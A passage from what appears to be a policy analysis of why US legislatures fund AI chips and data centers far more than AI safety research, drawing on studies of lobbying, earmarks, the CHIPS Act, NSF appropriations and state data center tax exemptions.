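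Survey answers may not match how people vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at referendums. From 1990 to 2022, state legislatures put eleven measures devoted to disaster prevention on general-election ballots. Voters approved nine of them, or 82 percent, compared with 75 percent of legislative referendums in general. With so few measures, the difference means little, since one more defeat would have put prevention below the average. But the results suggest that prevention is about as popular as other measures legislatures put to voters.

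These findings are compatible with those of Healy and Malhotra, because the survey told respondents what the governor had spent money on, whereas voters in real elections seldom find out. Gilens and colleagues suggest that news coverage concentrates on the damage and the response, and they cite research in which state legislators underestimated how much their constituents cared about preparedness. On this reading, the many supporters of prevention have little influence on legislators, because hardly anyone tells legislators about that support or tells voters what legislators did.

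Gilens and colleagues also compare disaster prevention with defense, which has similarly strong public support but a far larger budget. Defense might receive more money partly because national security is easier to understand or because defense contractors have influence, but the surveys did not test either explanation.

### Patients and future victims

Medical research also protects people against future harm, but it has a constituency that disaster prevention lacks. Since the 1980s, patients and their families have formed many groups that each campaign for research on a single disease. Rachel Kahn Best's *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012) examined these groups' effects using data on 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. Diseases with strong advocacy organizations received more federal research money, according to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how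 medical research is funded*.

Best found that the groups also led policymakers to start seeing patients, rather than scientists, as the beneficiaries of research funding. Policymakers also paid more attention to figures that compared diseases, such as research dollars per death. Once they saw patients as the beneficiaries, it mattered whether people thought a group of patients deserved help. Best said that lung cancer and liver disease lost out because of the stigma attached to them.

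Conditions were unusually favorable for advocates in the years she studied. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for medical research, was growing rapidly, so one group could gain without taking much from others. The same campaign would meet more resistance under a fixed ceiling like the one on CAISI's budget.

In *Can private money buy public science?*, Hegde and Sampat (2015) studied how lobbying influences a research agency, using data on 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008. Appropriators rarely need to write a disease into law because they can mention it in the report that accompanies an appropriations bill, a practice known as a "soft earmark". Diseases whose advocates lobbied more received more of these mentions. NIH then appeared to respond by inviting research proposals on particular subjects, but changed little about the grants for which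 scientists propose their own topics.

Lobbying had a modest overall effect, which NYU Stern, Hegde's business school, put at 3 to 15 percent of new NIH spending on rare diseases. Those diseases received less than a third of NIH grants, so lobbying of this sort would have redirected at most about 5 percent of the total. Lobbying worked best when scientists had recently made progress on a disease or when more people were dying of it. Lobbyists may therefore have given legislators useful information, but NIH might have spent more on some of these diseases anyway. Hegde and Sampat had to estimate spending on each disease by searching grant records for keywords, and they checked their estimates against NIH's own figures for 33 diseases.

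Both studies support the claim that causes get less money when they lack a constituency. The studies also help explain why patients can form one. People learn from a diagnosis that they belong to a group with a great deal at stake. They meet one another in clinics, and their relatives often campaign with them or after their deaths. But some patients cannot organize. People with pancreatic cancer often die soon after diagnosis and "don't have time to tell their stories", Best said in a statement quoted by Healio (2012), a medical news outlet.

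The economist Thomas Schelling described the underlying difference in a 1968 essay on the value of saving lives. People will give generously to save a particular sick child, but they care much less about a small drop in a death rate, even if it would save more children. Later writers have called the sick child an identifiable victim and the children saved by a lower death rate statistical victims. Suppose a safety measure lowers the yearly risk of death for a million people from 3 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. It saves ten lives a year, but nobody can tell whose, even afterwards, because the people who would have died look just like everyone else.

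Disease research mostly saves statistical lives too. A treatment may take decades to develop, and most of the people it helps will be diagnosed long after the campaign for it began. But these future patients have allies among today's patients, who have the same disease and want the same research. The future victims of an AI catastrophe have no such allies, because nobody has yet lived through one, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no survivors to organize. People whom AI has harmed in smaller ways, such as victims of fraud, can organize, but they may want the government to do quite different things.

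### What a seat on the committee is worth

An organized group still needs someone in Congress who can deliver the money. Universities offer a good test because many hire lobbyists to obtain earmarks, which are funds Congress gives to a named recipient without a scientific competition. Around 2000, earmarks made up about a tenth of federal funding for university research.

*Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2006) estimated how much lobbying increased universities' earmarks. A university that expects an earmark has more reason to hire a lobbyist, so a simple comparison of lobbying and earmarks would be misleading. The study therefore used instrumental variables, a method that looks only at differences in lobbying that arise for reasons unrelated to the earmarks. For universities represented by a member of the House Appropriations Committee, 10 percent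 more lobbying brought 2.8 percent more in earmarks. For those represented by a member of the Senate committee, it brought 3.5 percent more. Universities represented on neither committee gained little or nothing.

Those percentages can mean a large return. Suppose a university spends $100,000 on lobbying and receives $1.5 million in earmarks. If its House member sits on the committee, another $10,000 of lobbying brings 2.8 percent more in earmarks, or $42,000, which is $4.20 for each additional dollar.

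Estimates of the return per dollar of lobbying changed as the research was revised. The 2002 working paper put it at $11 to $17 with a seat on the Senate committee and $20 to $36 with one on the House committee. By 2005 the figure was just over $4.50 with a seat on either committee and $1.56 without one, according to Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005). The exact return is therefore uncertain, but the advantage of having a seat appears in every version. Universities with a seat also spent less on lobbying, so greater spending does not explain their advantage.

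Committee members seem to influence even grants that scientists compete for. Hegde and fellow researchers found that public universities with a member from their state on the relevant House subcommittee received 9 percent more in NIH grants than similar universities without one. They estimated that members had influenced the allocation of $1.7 billion out of $37 billion in 2001 and 2002, according to LabOnline's *Politics and research grants*.

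These results support the concentrated-benefits explanation, and they fit Mayhew's account of credit claiming, since a member can announce a grant to the local university. They don't show that lobbying works for everyone. An organization that campaigns for safety research without a home district would resemble the universities that had no appropriator representing them. A university with a safety laboratory in an appropriator's state might do much better, but it would be seeking money for itself, which might not go to the most useful research.

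### A reactor that outlived its purpose

Contracts can also keep a program going after the reason for it has disappeared. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll studied six federal attempts to develop commercial technology, including the Clinch River Breeder Reactor, a demonstration nuclear plant planned for Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

A breeder reactor produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. When Congress authorized the project in 1970, planners expected demand for electricity to keep rising quickly and uranium to become scarce, which would have made breeders worth their high construction costs. Then growth in electricity demand slowed, utilities canceled many ordinary reactors, and uranium turned out to be plentiful enough that nobody was likely to need breeders for decades. Meanwhile, the plant's expected cost rose from about $700 million in 1972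 to more than $3 billion by the early 1980s.

President Carter tried to cancel the plant in 1977, mainly because breeders produce plutonium, which can be used in weapons. Congress kept paying for it. By then Westinghouse, General Electric and other companies were designing and building components in several states, so members of Congress far from Tennessee had local reasons to vote for the reactor. Howard Baker of Tennessee, who became Senate majority leader in 1981, was also a powerful defender of the project. The Senate did not refuse further money until October 1983, after environmental groups and fiscal conservatives had joined forces against it. The government had spent well over $1 billion, and workers had done little more at the site than prepare the ground.

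Cohen and Noll argued that technology programs are commonly in danger of starting construction before the research is finished and continuing when the results are bad. Early research employs few people in few places, so it has little besides its scientific merit to attract political support. Construction brings large contracts to many districts, which gives legislators a reason to start it early and keep it going. NASA's work on communications satellites, which Cohen and Noll judged a success, lost its funding in 1973.

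Their account supports the explanations from concentrated benefits and from jobs. It also suggests that legislatures might prefer data centers to safety research, whatever their members think of AI, because safety research rarely reaches a stage at which it needs large buildings. But six programs are a small sample, and contracts were not the only reason for members' votes. Some believed that the country needed breeders for its energy security, and members who already favored a project may have worked harder to win its contracts for their states or districts.

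## 2018 to 2022: chips and AI as a response to China

Chip factories offered Congress large construction contracts, like those that had kept the Clinch River reactor project going. Congress could also justify the factories on security grounds, an argument its members had begun making for AI several years before they paid for any factories. In August 2018 Congress used its annual defense authorization act to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and asked it how the United States should advance AI to meet its security and defense needs.

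### The commission on AI

NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) lists the commission's fifteen members. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. These companies stood to gain from much of what the commission recommended, which fits the concentrated-benefits explanation. But many of the people who knew the technology well worked for such companies, so any expert commission would probably have included some of them. Another member, Jason Matheny, had published research on the risk of human extinction.

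The commissioners concluded that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They wanted the government to double its spending on non-defense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. That spending was just under $1 billion in 2020, according to NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, and the target was close to what the government spent on biomedical research. They called for an immediate $40 billion as a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions to follow, The Washington Times (2021) reported. A draft also proposed about $30 billion more for microelectronics over five years, according to Defense Daily. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

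Peterson (2021) noted that these sums were well above the targets in the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress had just passed. That act concerned civilian research but became law as part of the January 2021 defense authorization act, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

The commission also addressed safety, warning that if AI systems were unreliable or unpredictable, "Congress will not fund them" and military operators would not use them. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* recommended more research on making AI secure, robust and easier to interpret. It said the government needed an entirely new type of testing and called for NIST to maintain standards, performance measures and tools for judging AI models. CAISI now does some of this work.

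Safety was therefore part of the national security case for AI before the government had a safety institute. But the commissioners mostly treated it as a condition for using AI. They worried more about systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions or that an enemy can fool than about a system so capable that its developers lose control of it. They urged the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, but opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

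Congress fell far short of the commission's research target. Non-defense AI research received roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, about a fifth of the $16 billion planned for that year, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. The Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation* describes spending as flat at about that level for four years. Most of this money counts as capability spending, so legislators limited funding even for research that would make AI more powerful.

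### From a shortage to a law

Congress went further on chips than the commission's draft had proposed. The January 2021 defense act had already authorized subsidies for chip factories but provided no money, and supporters spent the next eighteen months trying to get it.

Their long-term argument was that the American share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2020, by an industry association's figures in fDi Intelligence. Their urgent argument was the worldwide chip shortage caused by the pandemic. The Commerce Department warned in early 2022 that companies had only a five-day supply of some key chips, according to Axios' *Frustrated with Congress, Intel delays chips groundbreaking ceremony* (2022). The shortage mostly involved older types of chips, such as those in cars, rather than the advanced processors that train AI, and new factories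 would take years to build, so they could not end it. But the shortage showed voters and legislators what a cut in supply would be like.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, also wanted to expand the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. He put that plan into a broader package on competition with China and attached the chip money, hoping to win votes from both parties, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Senate passed the package in the summer of 2021. The House passed its own version in early 2022, with less focus on China and more protection for the NSF's basic research. Negotiations between the chambers then stalled.

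Chip companies put pressure on Congress by linking the money to particular projects. When Intel (2022) announced two factories near Columbus, Ohio, in January, it warned that the scope and pace of the expansion would "depend heavily on funding from the CHIPS Act". In June it postponed the groundbreaking ceremony, though not construction, because Congress had not acted. That same month, *Intel CEO threatens to expand in Europe over U.S.* (Gordon, 2022) reported chief executive Pat Gelsinger's warning that Intel might build in Europe instead. GlobalFoundries, which was considering a larger site in New York, said the funding would affect how fast it expanded in the United States.

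These threats show how a concentrated beneficiary can influence legislators without changing their minds about policy. Intel could take a specific project away from Ohio, and the state's legislators would have to explain the loss to voters. If safety researchers moved abroad or took jobs in industry, few voters would notice.

Tim Ryan, an Ohio Democrat running for the Senate, combined the security and jobs arguments when he said delay was helping China and holding up a "$20 billion economic shot in the arm for Ohio". He lost the election that November, so the argument did not guarantee a win, even in the state with the factories.

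In July 2022 the Senate considered passing the chip subsidies without the science programs, according to AIP's *Compromise Version of COMPETES Act Set for Final Votes*. The final bill, the CHIPS and Science Act, kept both. It provided $52.7 billion in grants and other support for the chip industry and created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing, according to the accounting firm EY (2022). The Senate passed it 64 to 33, with 17 Republicans in favor, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Passes Chips-Plus Package, House Passage Imminent* (2022).

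Just after the Senate vote on the chips bill, Schumer announced a deal on a separate reconciliation bill. Republicans considered this a betrayal, and House Republican leaders urged their members to vote against the chips bill. According to AIP's *Long-Awaited 'CHIPS and Science Act' Headed to Biden Following Congressional Drama*, the House still passed it by 243 votes to 187. 24 Republicans voted for it, while only one had supported the earlier House bill. It is unclear from the vote whether those Republicans cared more about China or about factories in their states.

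### A credit that grew

The tax credit covers a chip factory's building and equipment, and a company that owes too little tax to use the credit can take it as cash. The law does not cap the total value of the credits.

In March 2025 President Trump called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing" and asked Congress to get rid of it. In July he signed a law that raised the act's tax credit to 35 percent for projects that enter service after 2025, which added $1 billion to the credit on a $10 billion factory. The law passed through reconciliation, so it needed no Democratic votes.

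However, the new law kept a deadline. Companies must begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify, so the industry still has to return to Congress if it wants the credit for later projects.

### What happened to the factories in Ohio

Intel's plans for Ohio have changed considerably since Congress passed the act. The figures below come from Intel's 2022 announcement, WHIO-TV (2026), the *Intel in Ohio* page from the state development agency JobsOhio, and Asianet Newsable's *Intel's $28B Ohio Chip Project Hits Construction Milestone After Years Of Delays*.

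| | Plan in January 2022 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First production | End of 2025 | 2030 or 2031 |
| Investment | More than $20 billion | $28 billion planned, $5.26 billion spent by the end of 2025 |
| Intel employees | 3,000 | 162 at the end of 2025 |
| Construction work | 7,000 jobs over the course of the project | More than 10 million hours by October |

Ten million hours is 5,000 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year, or an average of about 1,250 full-time workers since construction began in 2022. This is consistent with the promise of 7,000 jobs, because many people may have worked on the site for only part of that time.

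The number of Intel employees in Ohio is growing slowly and was 69 at the end of 2023, according to Business Journal Daily's *Report Outlines Progress of Intel Project in Ohio*. Intel promised the 3,000 jobs once the factories were operating, so it has not yet broken its promise, but people who expected those jobs in 2025 will have to wait at least five more years.

The main problem was a lack of customers. Gelsinger left at the end of 2024, and his successor, Lip-Bu Tan, slowed construction because he thought Intel had invested too much too soon. WVXU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026) quotes a county commissioner who believed in August 2026 that Intel had not yet ordered the chip-making machines, but still considered the project "too big to fail". In October, crews installed the first major structural truss.

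The subsidies are an expensive way to create jobs. According to NIST, Intel finalized a federal award of $7.86 billion in November 2024, and the Commerce Department estimated that the company's plans in four states would support about 10,000 manufacturing jobs and 20,000 construction jobs. That is $786,000 per manufacturing job, before counting the tax credit. Taxpayers may get some of that money back, because in August 2025 the government exchanged the unpaid part of the award for Intel shares. If all $28 billion of the Ohio investment qualifies for the 35 percent credit, the credit alone will cost $9.8 billion, or about $3.3 million for each of the 3,000 jobs.

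Politicians could claim credit without waiting for the factories to open. Governor Mike DeWine called Intel's 2022 announcement "monumental news for the state of Ohio". In his 2026 State of the State speech, he praised two aviation companies for creating jobs and did not mention Intel. This fits Mayhew's account of credit claiming, since a politician whose project disappoints can talk about another one.

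### The case for paying chip makers

The subsidies may still have been a good use of public money. John Vinh, an analyst, told WVXU that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the vast majority of the world's high-end chips. A war or blockade could cut off that supply for years.

If such a disaster had a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost the United States $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year. Factories at home that reduced this loss by a fifth would be worth $2 billion a year, or $60 billion over thirty years without discounting for interest. That is slightly more than the $52.7 billion in the act. If the probability were half as high, the factories would be worth only $30 billion. Nobody can estimate these figures with much confidence.

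The market won't provide enough of this protection. A phone maker that pays extra for American chips bears the whole cost, but everyone who depends on a stable supply shares the benefit.

The second argument for subsidies is that investment has spillovers, or benefits to people outside the company that pays for it. For example, a factory trains workers whom other companies later hire. Suppose a $10 billion factory would earn its owner $9 billion and bring others $3 billion. The company won't build it, although the total benefit exceeds the cost. A 25 percent credit lowers the company's cost to $7.5 billion, so it builds the factory, and the country gains $2 billion overall.

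But if the same factory would earn $11 billion, the company would have built it anyway, and the credit is a gift of $2.5 billion. Legislators cannot easily tell which case applies, and the company has an incentive to say it needs the money. Intel did not delay construction in 2022 while it waited for Congress, and it slowed down later, after Congress had provided the subsidies, which suggests that demand for its chips mattered at least as much as federal money.

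Spillovers also justify spending on research, and perhaps more strongly, because many people can use a published discovery at once. CSIS makes this argument for public AI research in general. It lists interpretability among its examples of work that offers limited short-term returns to any one company. Interpretability is the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs, and it is a central part of safety research.

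The supply argument is even more like the argument for AI safety. In both cases, taxpayers would pay now to reduce the chance of a rare disaster, and the benefit would be spread across the whole country. Congress paid to protect against a loss of chips, so a diffuse benefit and an uncertain danger do not by themselves prevent legislators from acting. But companies also wanted the chip subsidies, and states wanted the factories.

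### The science half of the act

Congress approved the act's science programs in the same vote as the chip funding and justified them partly by the same rivalry with China. But while the act itself provided the chip money, it only authorized the sums for science, which appropriators would still have to provide. AIP warned at the time that appropriators had fallen well short of similar targets in laws of 2007 and 2010.

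They fell short again. The NSF figures through 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), and the 2026 appropriation comes from Griffin (2026), who writes for a company that helps researchers find grants.

| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated | Share of authorized sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion | 83% |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | 58% |
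| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion | 54% |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.75 billion | 49% |

The 2023 appropriation includes about $1 billion in supplemental money. Over the four years, Congress provided about $37 billion of the $62 billion it had authorized, or 59 percent. The president also canceled $234 million in 2025 funding that Congress had set aside for research facilities.

The NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's science office together received 12 percent less than the authorized amount in 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. The House and Senate bills for 2024 would have left them about 28 percent short, based on figures in the federation's *CHIPS and Science*.

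Authorizations are partly aspirational, so the gap between authorized and actual funding exaggerates how badly Congress treated science. A 2023 agreement on the debt limit also capped annual spending in 2024 and 2025, which constrained funding for many programs. Congress also protected the NSF from a much larger cut for 2026, when the White House requested $3.9 billion for the agency, less than half of what it received.

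But Congress was appropriating less than it authorized even before those caps. For 2007, it authorized $9.8 billion for the NSF and appropriated $5.9 billion. Legislators can win praise for voting for the large figure and leave the appropriators to approve less later. After the 2022 vote, the Senate Commerce Committee celebrated "the largest five-year research and development budget in U.S. history", though most of that money had not yet been appropriated.

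So part of the gap between AI capability and safety spending is a gap between funding for factories and funding for research. Most research, whether or not it concerns safety, has diffuse benefits and needs new money every year. This doesn't explain the whole gap. If appropriators had given CAISI 59 percent of the $100 million that Obernolte thinks it needs, it would have received $59 million in 2026, but it received $10 million. The comparison is rough because Obernolte's estimate is not a target set in law, but CAISI seems to have been funded less fully than ordinary science.

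### What safety research received

The government had no AI safety institute in these years, and money for safety research was scattered among programs with other names. The first NSF program devoted to the subject, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, opened in early 2023. It funded research on how to keep machine-learning systems safe in conditions their designers did not foresee. The NSF planned to award about $20 million over two years, part of it from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

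The chip industry's $52.7 billion was more than 2,600 times as much. A comparison with other AI research is more informative because it leaves out the cost of buildings. The NSF spent about $636 million on AI in 2024, so a safety program of $10 million a year was about 1.6 percent of its AI spending. Some of its other AI grants surely contributed to safety, so the true share was higher, but the budget doesn't show how much higher.

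The philanthropy's contribution fits Walker's finding that patrons can make up for a lack of members. It also means $20 million overstates what Congress was willing to pay. NIST worked on safety too, and in January 2023 it published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks that the National AI Initiative Act had required it to write.

Congress has continued to express support for such research without specifying how much to spend on it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Senate appropriators endorsed NSF research on the "transparency, interpretability, and explainability of AI" in their report on the 2026 bill but named no sum. They did tell the NSF to spend at least as much on AI overall as Congress had provided in 2024. The White House's 2026 request would have increased the NSF's AI spending by 3 percent even while cutting the agency's budget by 57 percent.

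### Why chips were easier to justify

The national-security legibility explanation is easier to test when split into four parts: a named adversary, a countable product, an existing budget account and a committee responsible for the subject. Chip factories, ordinary science and safety research differ on these parts, so comparing them helps show which parts mattered.

| | Chip factories | NSF science | AI safety research |
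|---|---|---|---|
| **Named adversary** | China | China, mainly in the Senate's version | Only for theft and misuse |
| **Countable product** | Factories and chips | Papers and trained students, but not their value | Tests completed, but not disasters prevented |
| **Existing account** | None for factory subsidies | Yes | Yes, at NSF and NIST |
| **Responsible committee** | Several | Yes | Yes, the same science committees |

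No existing budget account suited chip factories, so Congress had to create a fund for them in the Commerce Department, a civilian agency with little experience of paying companies to build factories. Several committees had jurisdiction over the subject, and the tax credit involved still others. Science funding fell short even though it had a long-standing account and established committees. An existing account and a responsible committee may make funding easier, but they did not decide the outcome here.

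Citing competition with China did not guarantee funding either. Senator Schumer used that argument to win votes for science, but the appropriations did not follow. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) made the same argument for both AI research and chips. Congress gave AI research about a fifth of the 2025 target and gave the chip industry more than the commission's draft had proposed.

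The idea that legislatures fund products they can count fits the results better. Legislators could picture the factories and track the American share of world manufacturing from year to year. But factories also bring jobs to particular districts and large subsidies to a few companies, so this case can't separate the effect of legibility from the effects of jobs and concentrated benefits. Separating them would require a security purchase that is easy to count but has no powerful supplier, or a large industrial subsidy with no link to an adversary.

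People who want more safety spending could justify it more easily by emphasizing theft by China and attacks that use AI. The commission did something similar when it argued that soldiers would not use unreliable systems. But this emphasis could lead Congress to fund research on threats from enemies and leave out research on accidents, which can happen without an enemy.

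## State tax breaks for data centers and the promise of jobs

Congress justified the chip subsidies by rivalry with China as well as by jobs, so it is hard to tell how much the jobs mattered. State tax breaks for data centers are a better test because state legislatures don't conduct foreign policy and have defended these breaks mainly as a source of jobs and investment. But a few large companies receive most of the money, so this case can't separate the effect of jobs from the effect of concentrated benefits.

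Data centers train and run AI models, but they also run websites, video streaming and business software, and the tax breaks apply to all of these uses. Only part of the lost revenue is therefore spending on AI capability, and the states' figures don't show how much.

### How the exemption works

Most states charge sales tax on computers. A data center exemption removes that tax from servers, network equipment, cooling systems and backup generators. In return, the operator must invest a minimum sum and create a minimum number of jobs.

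| | Minimum investment | Minimum jobs | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Virginia** | $150 million | 50 | Until 2035 |
| **Texas, standard project** | $200 million | 20 | Up to 15 years |
| **Texas, large project** | $500 million | 40 | 20 years |
| **Georgia, largest counties** | $250 million | 25 | Until 2033 |
| **Georgia, smallest counties** | $25 million | 5 | Until 2033 |

Some states offer more generous tax breaks. Indiana's can last 50 years and Wisconsin's have no time limit, according to the American Economic Liberties Project (2025), which opposes concentrated corporate power. Texas also exempts the electricity data centers buy.

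The state keeps losing revenue after the building opens, because operators replace their servers about every five years and the replacements are exempt too. A large Texas project that buys $1 billion of equipment would save $62.5 million at the state's 6.25 percent rate. If it bought the same amount again every five years, it would save $250 million over the 20 years of the exemption. The law requires only 40 jobs in return, so the state would give up $6.25 million for each required job.

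### How the exemptions spread, and what they cost

Virginia was the seventh state to adopt a data center tax exemption, in 2008. By late 2024, 34 states had one, including all of Virginia's neighbors, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the Virginia legislature's audit office. The National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption* put the number at 37 in November 2026, counting exemptions of any form.

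In April 2025, the ten states with the largest reported losses from data center tax breaks were giving up about $3.1 billion a year in total, according to Bloomberg Tax's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025). That figure came from Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns against such subsidies. Its 2026 figures, which AutoInformed reprinted, put the yearly loss at $2.5 billion in Georgia, nearly $2 billion in Virginia, $1.6 billion in Ohio and $1.3 billion in Texas. These four states now lose more than $7 billion a year, although the figures cover different years and some include local revenue.

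The exemptions have cost far more than legislators expected. Texas estimated in 2013 that its exemption would cost $14.6 million over the 2014–15 budget cycle, and now expects it to cost $3.3 billion in 2028–29. Virginia's earlier estimates were $80 million to $100 million a year, according to JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025). The cost passed $1 billion in fiscal 2024, though part of the increase came from better reporting by companies. Virginia state senator Scott Surovell has said that legislators in 2008 expected a cost of at most $1.54 million a year, but the 2008 exemption covered very few places, and the statewide one dates from 2010.

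The AI boom then led companies to buy far more equipment, which raised the cost of the exemptions. Fourteen states, including Indiana, Louisiana and North Carolina, publish no comprehensive yearly figure for the lost revenue (Hardy, 2026, *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says*). Voters in those states have little chance of tracing a budget shortfall to a legislator's vote for the exemption.

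### What Virginia gets for its money

Northern Virginia is the largest data center market in the world. Virginia's tax exemption for data centers saved companies $928.6 million in fiscal 2023. Of that, $683 million would have gone to the state and the rest to local and regional governments. The state's next-largest business incentive was worth $74 million. About 30 data center companies claimed the exemption, and a few of them received most of the savings.

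JLARC estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in Virginia, a figure that the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, also cites. Construction and equipping accounted for 59,000 of them, including jobs at suppliers and at restaurants where the workers spend their wages. A typical data center takes 12 to 18 months to build and needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction, but only about 50 once it is running. Most of these jobs will therefore last only if companies keep building data centers in Virginia.

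The cost per job depends heavily on which jobs one counts. Operators reported 9,395 direct jobs and $1.94 billion in tax savings for fiscal 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). That is about $207,000 per job in one year, roughly twice what the average data center worker earns. JLARC's estimate of 84 jobs per $1 million of exemption is equivalent to about $12,000 per job, because it includes construction and indirect jobs. By that measure, the exemption did better than the average Virginia incentive, which added 58 jobs per $1 million.

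JLARC also estimated that the state got back 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it waived. That figure counts every waived dollar as a loss, even though a company that would otherwise have built in Ohio would have paid Virginia nothing. Whether the exemption pays for itself depends on how much of the investment would have come without it.

Let f be the share of investment that came only because of the exemption, R the other tax revenue that the data centers generate, and C the sales tax waived. Without the exemption, governments would lose fR, but they would collect sales tax on the investment that still came, which is (1 − f)C. The net gain from the exemption is therefore

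fR − (1 − f)C

The Department of Taxation estimated that investment in fiscal 2024 and 2025 would generate $5.35 billion over five years, $1.72 billion for the state and $3.63 billion for local governments. The waived tax was $3.23 billion. Dividing that loss between state and local governments in the same proportion as in 2023 gives these results:

| Share of investment due to the exemption | State | Local and regional governments | Total |
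|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +$1.31 billion | +$3.18 billion | +$4.49 billion |
| 30% | −$1.15 billion | +$0.49 billion | −$0.66 billion |

Governments as a whole break even if about 38 percent of the investment is due to the exemption, while the state alone needs 58 percent. At 90 percent, the department estimates a gain of only $1.25 billion, because it subtracts all the waived tax, including tax on equipment that would have gone to other states. The inputs are also uncertain because companies reported their own figures and nobody checked them independently.

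The 90 percent figure comes from JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019). The Thomas Jefferson Institute, a Virginia think tank, objected that this was an assumption and that JLARC had assumed only 10 percent for some other incentives. Georgia used the 90 percent figure in its own 2022 evaluation. In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, Justice and Shepherd (2025) replaced it with an estimate from a statistical model based on data centers in all 50 states, and concluded that only 30 percent of recent construction in Georgia was due to the exemption.

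The Georgia estimate uses better data, but it may not apply to Virginia. Companies told JLARC that the exemption was a key consideration, but they had good reason to say so whether or not it was true. JLARC also noted that the major markets in California and northern New Jersey, which have no exemption, are smaller than their locations would suggest. This is some evidence that exemptions matter, though expensive land or power could also explain the markets' size.

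### The contest between states

If companies go wherever taxes are lowest, states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two states would each get one data center if they had the same tax rules. Each data center would pay $40 million in sales tax, unless exempt, and generate $50 million in other taxes. If only one state offers a sales tax exemption, it gets both data centers. The first figure in each cell is State A's revenue and the second is State B's, in millions of dollars.

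| | B charges sales tax | B exempts |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges sales tax** | 90, 90 | 0, 100 |
| **A exempts** | 100, 0 | 50, 50 |

If State B offers no exemption, State A receives $100 million by offering one and $90 million by not. If State B does offer one, State A receives $50 million by matching it and nothing otherwise. State A therefore does better with an exemption in either case, and so does State B. Both offer exemptions and receive $50 million each, although they could have had $90 million each by agreeing not to.

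The result changes if most investment stays where it is. Suppose that a state charging sales tax loses only 30 percent of its data center investment to a rival with an exemption, in line with the Georgia estimate. It keeps 70 percent of $90 million, or $63 million, which is more than the $50 million it would get by matching the exemption. A state that exempts alone gets 1.3 times $50 million, or $65 million, which is less than the $90 million it would get if both charged the tax. On these figures, both states would do better to charge the tax even without an agreement, and legislators who offer exemptions give up revenue without being forced to by competition.

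Legislators' behavior makes more sense as credit claiming. A state gets more data centers with a tax exemption than without one, whatever its rival does, so a legislator who wants to attend groundbreakings should always vote for the exemption. Much of the lost revenue comes years later, when companies replace their servers.

The job requirements give legislators a number to announce, but they may do little to increase hiring. Illinois requires each subsidized data center to create 20 jobs, and 22 of the 27 created exactly 20, according to The Bond Buyer, a public finance newspaper. In Texas, auditors found that six of the first 20 data centers they reviewed had not met the law's requirements.

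Counties compete in the same way. JLARC calculated that a data center with $150 million of computer equipment would pay $10.8 million in local equipment tax over five years in one Virginia county and only $0.4 million in another.

### The case for the exemptions

Defenders argue that exempting data center equipment from sales tax isn't a subsidy. Economists generally want sales taxes to fall on what consumers buy, because a tax on a company's equipment raises its prices, and customers then pay sales tax on the higher price. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) says that states almost always exempt business equipment for this reason. If defenders are right, much of the lost revenue is money that states shouldn't collect anyway.

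The argument against taxing equipment is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the laws that states passed. Walczak (2025), in *State Taxation of Data Centers*, agrees with the argument and notes that states often attach conditions to the exemption. A legislature that wanted to avoid taxing equipment would not need to require 50 jobs or $150 million of investment. These conditions exclude small companies, which may buy the same servers.

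The evidence for local benefits is better. Data centers provided 31 percent of Loudoun County's local revenue in fiscal 2023, which helped the county lower its real estate tax rate. Mecklenburg County used its data center revenue to build schools. In East Wenatchee, Washington, property tax rates fell by about 20 percent between 2023 and 2025 as data centers added to the tax base, according to the Washington Department of Revenue (2025). Data centers also bring few employees, so they add little to the cost of schools and roads. But among the five Virginia localities with the most developed data center markets, the industry's share of local revenue ranged from less than 1 percent to 31 percent.

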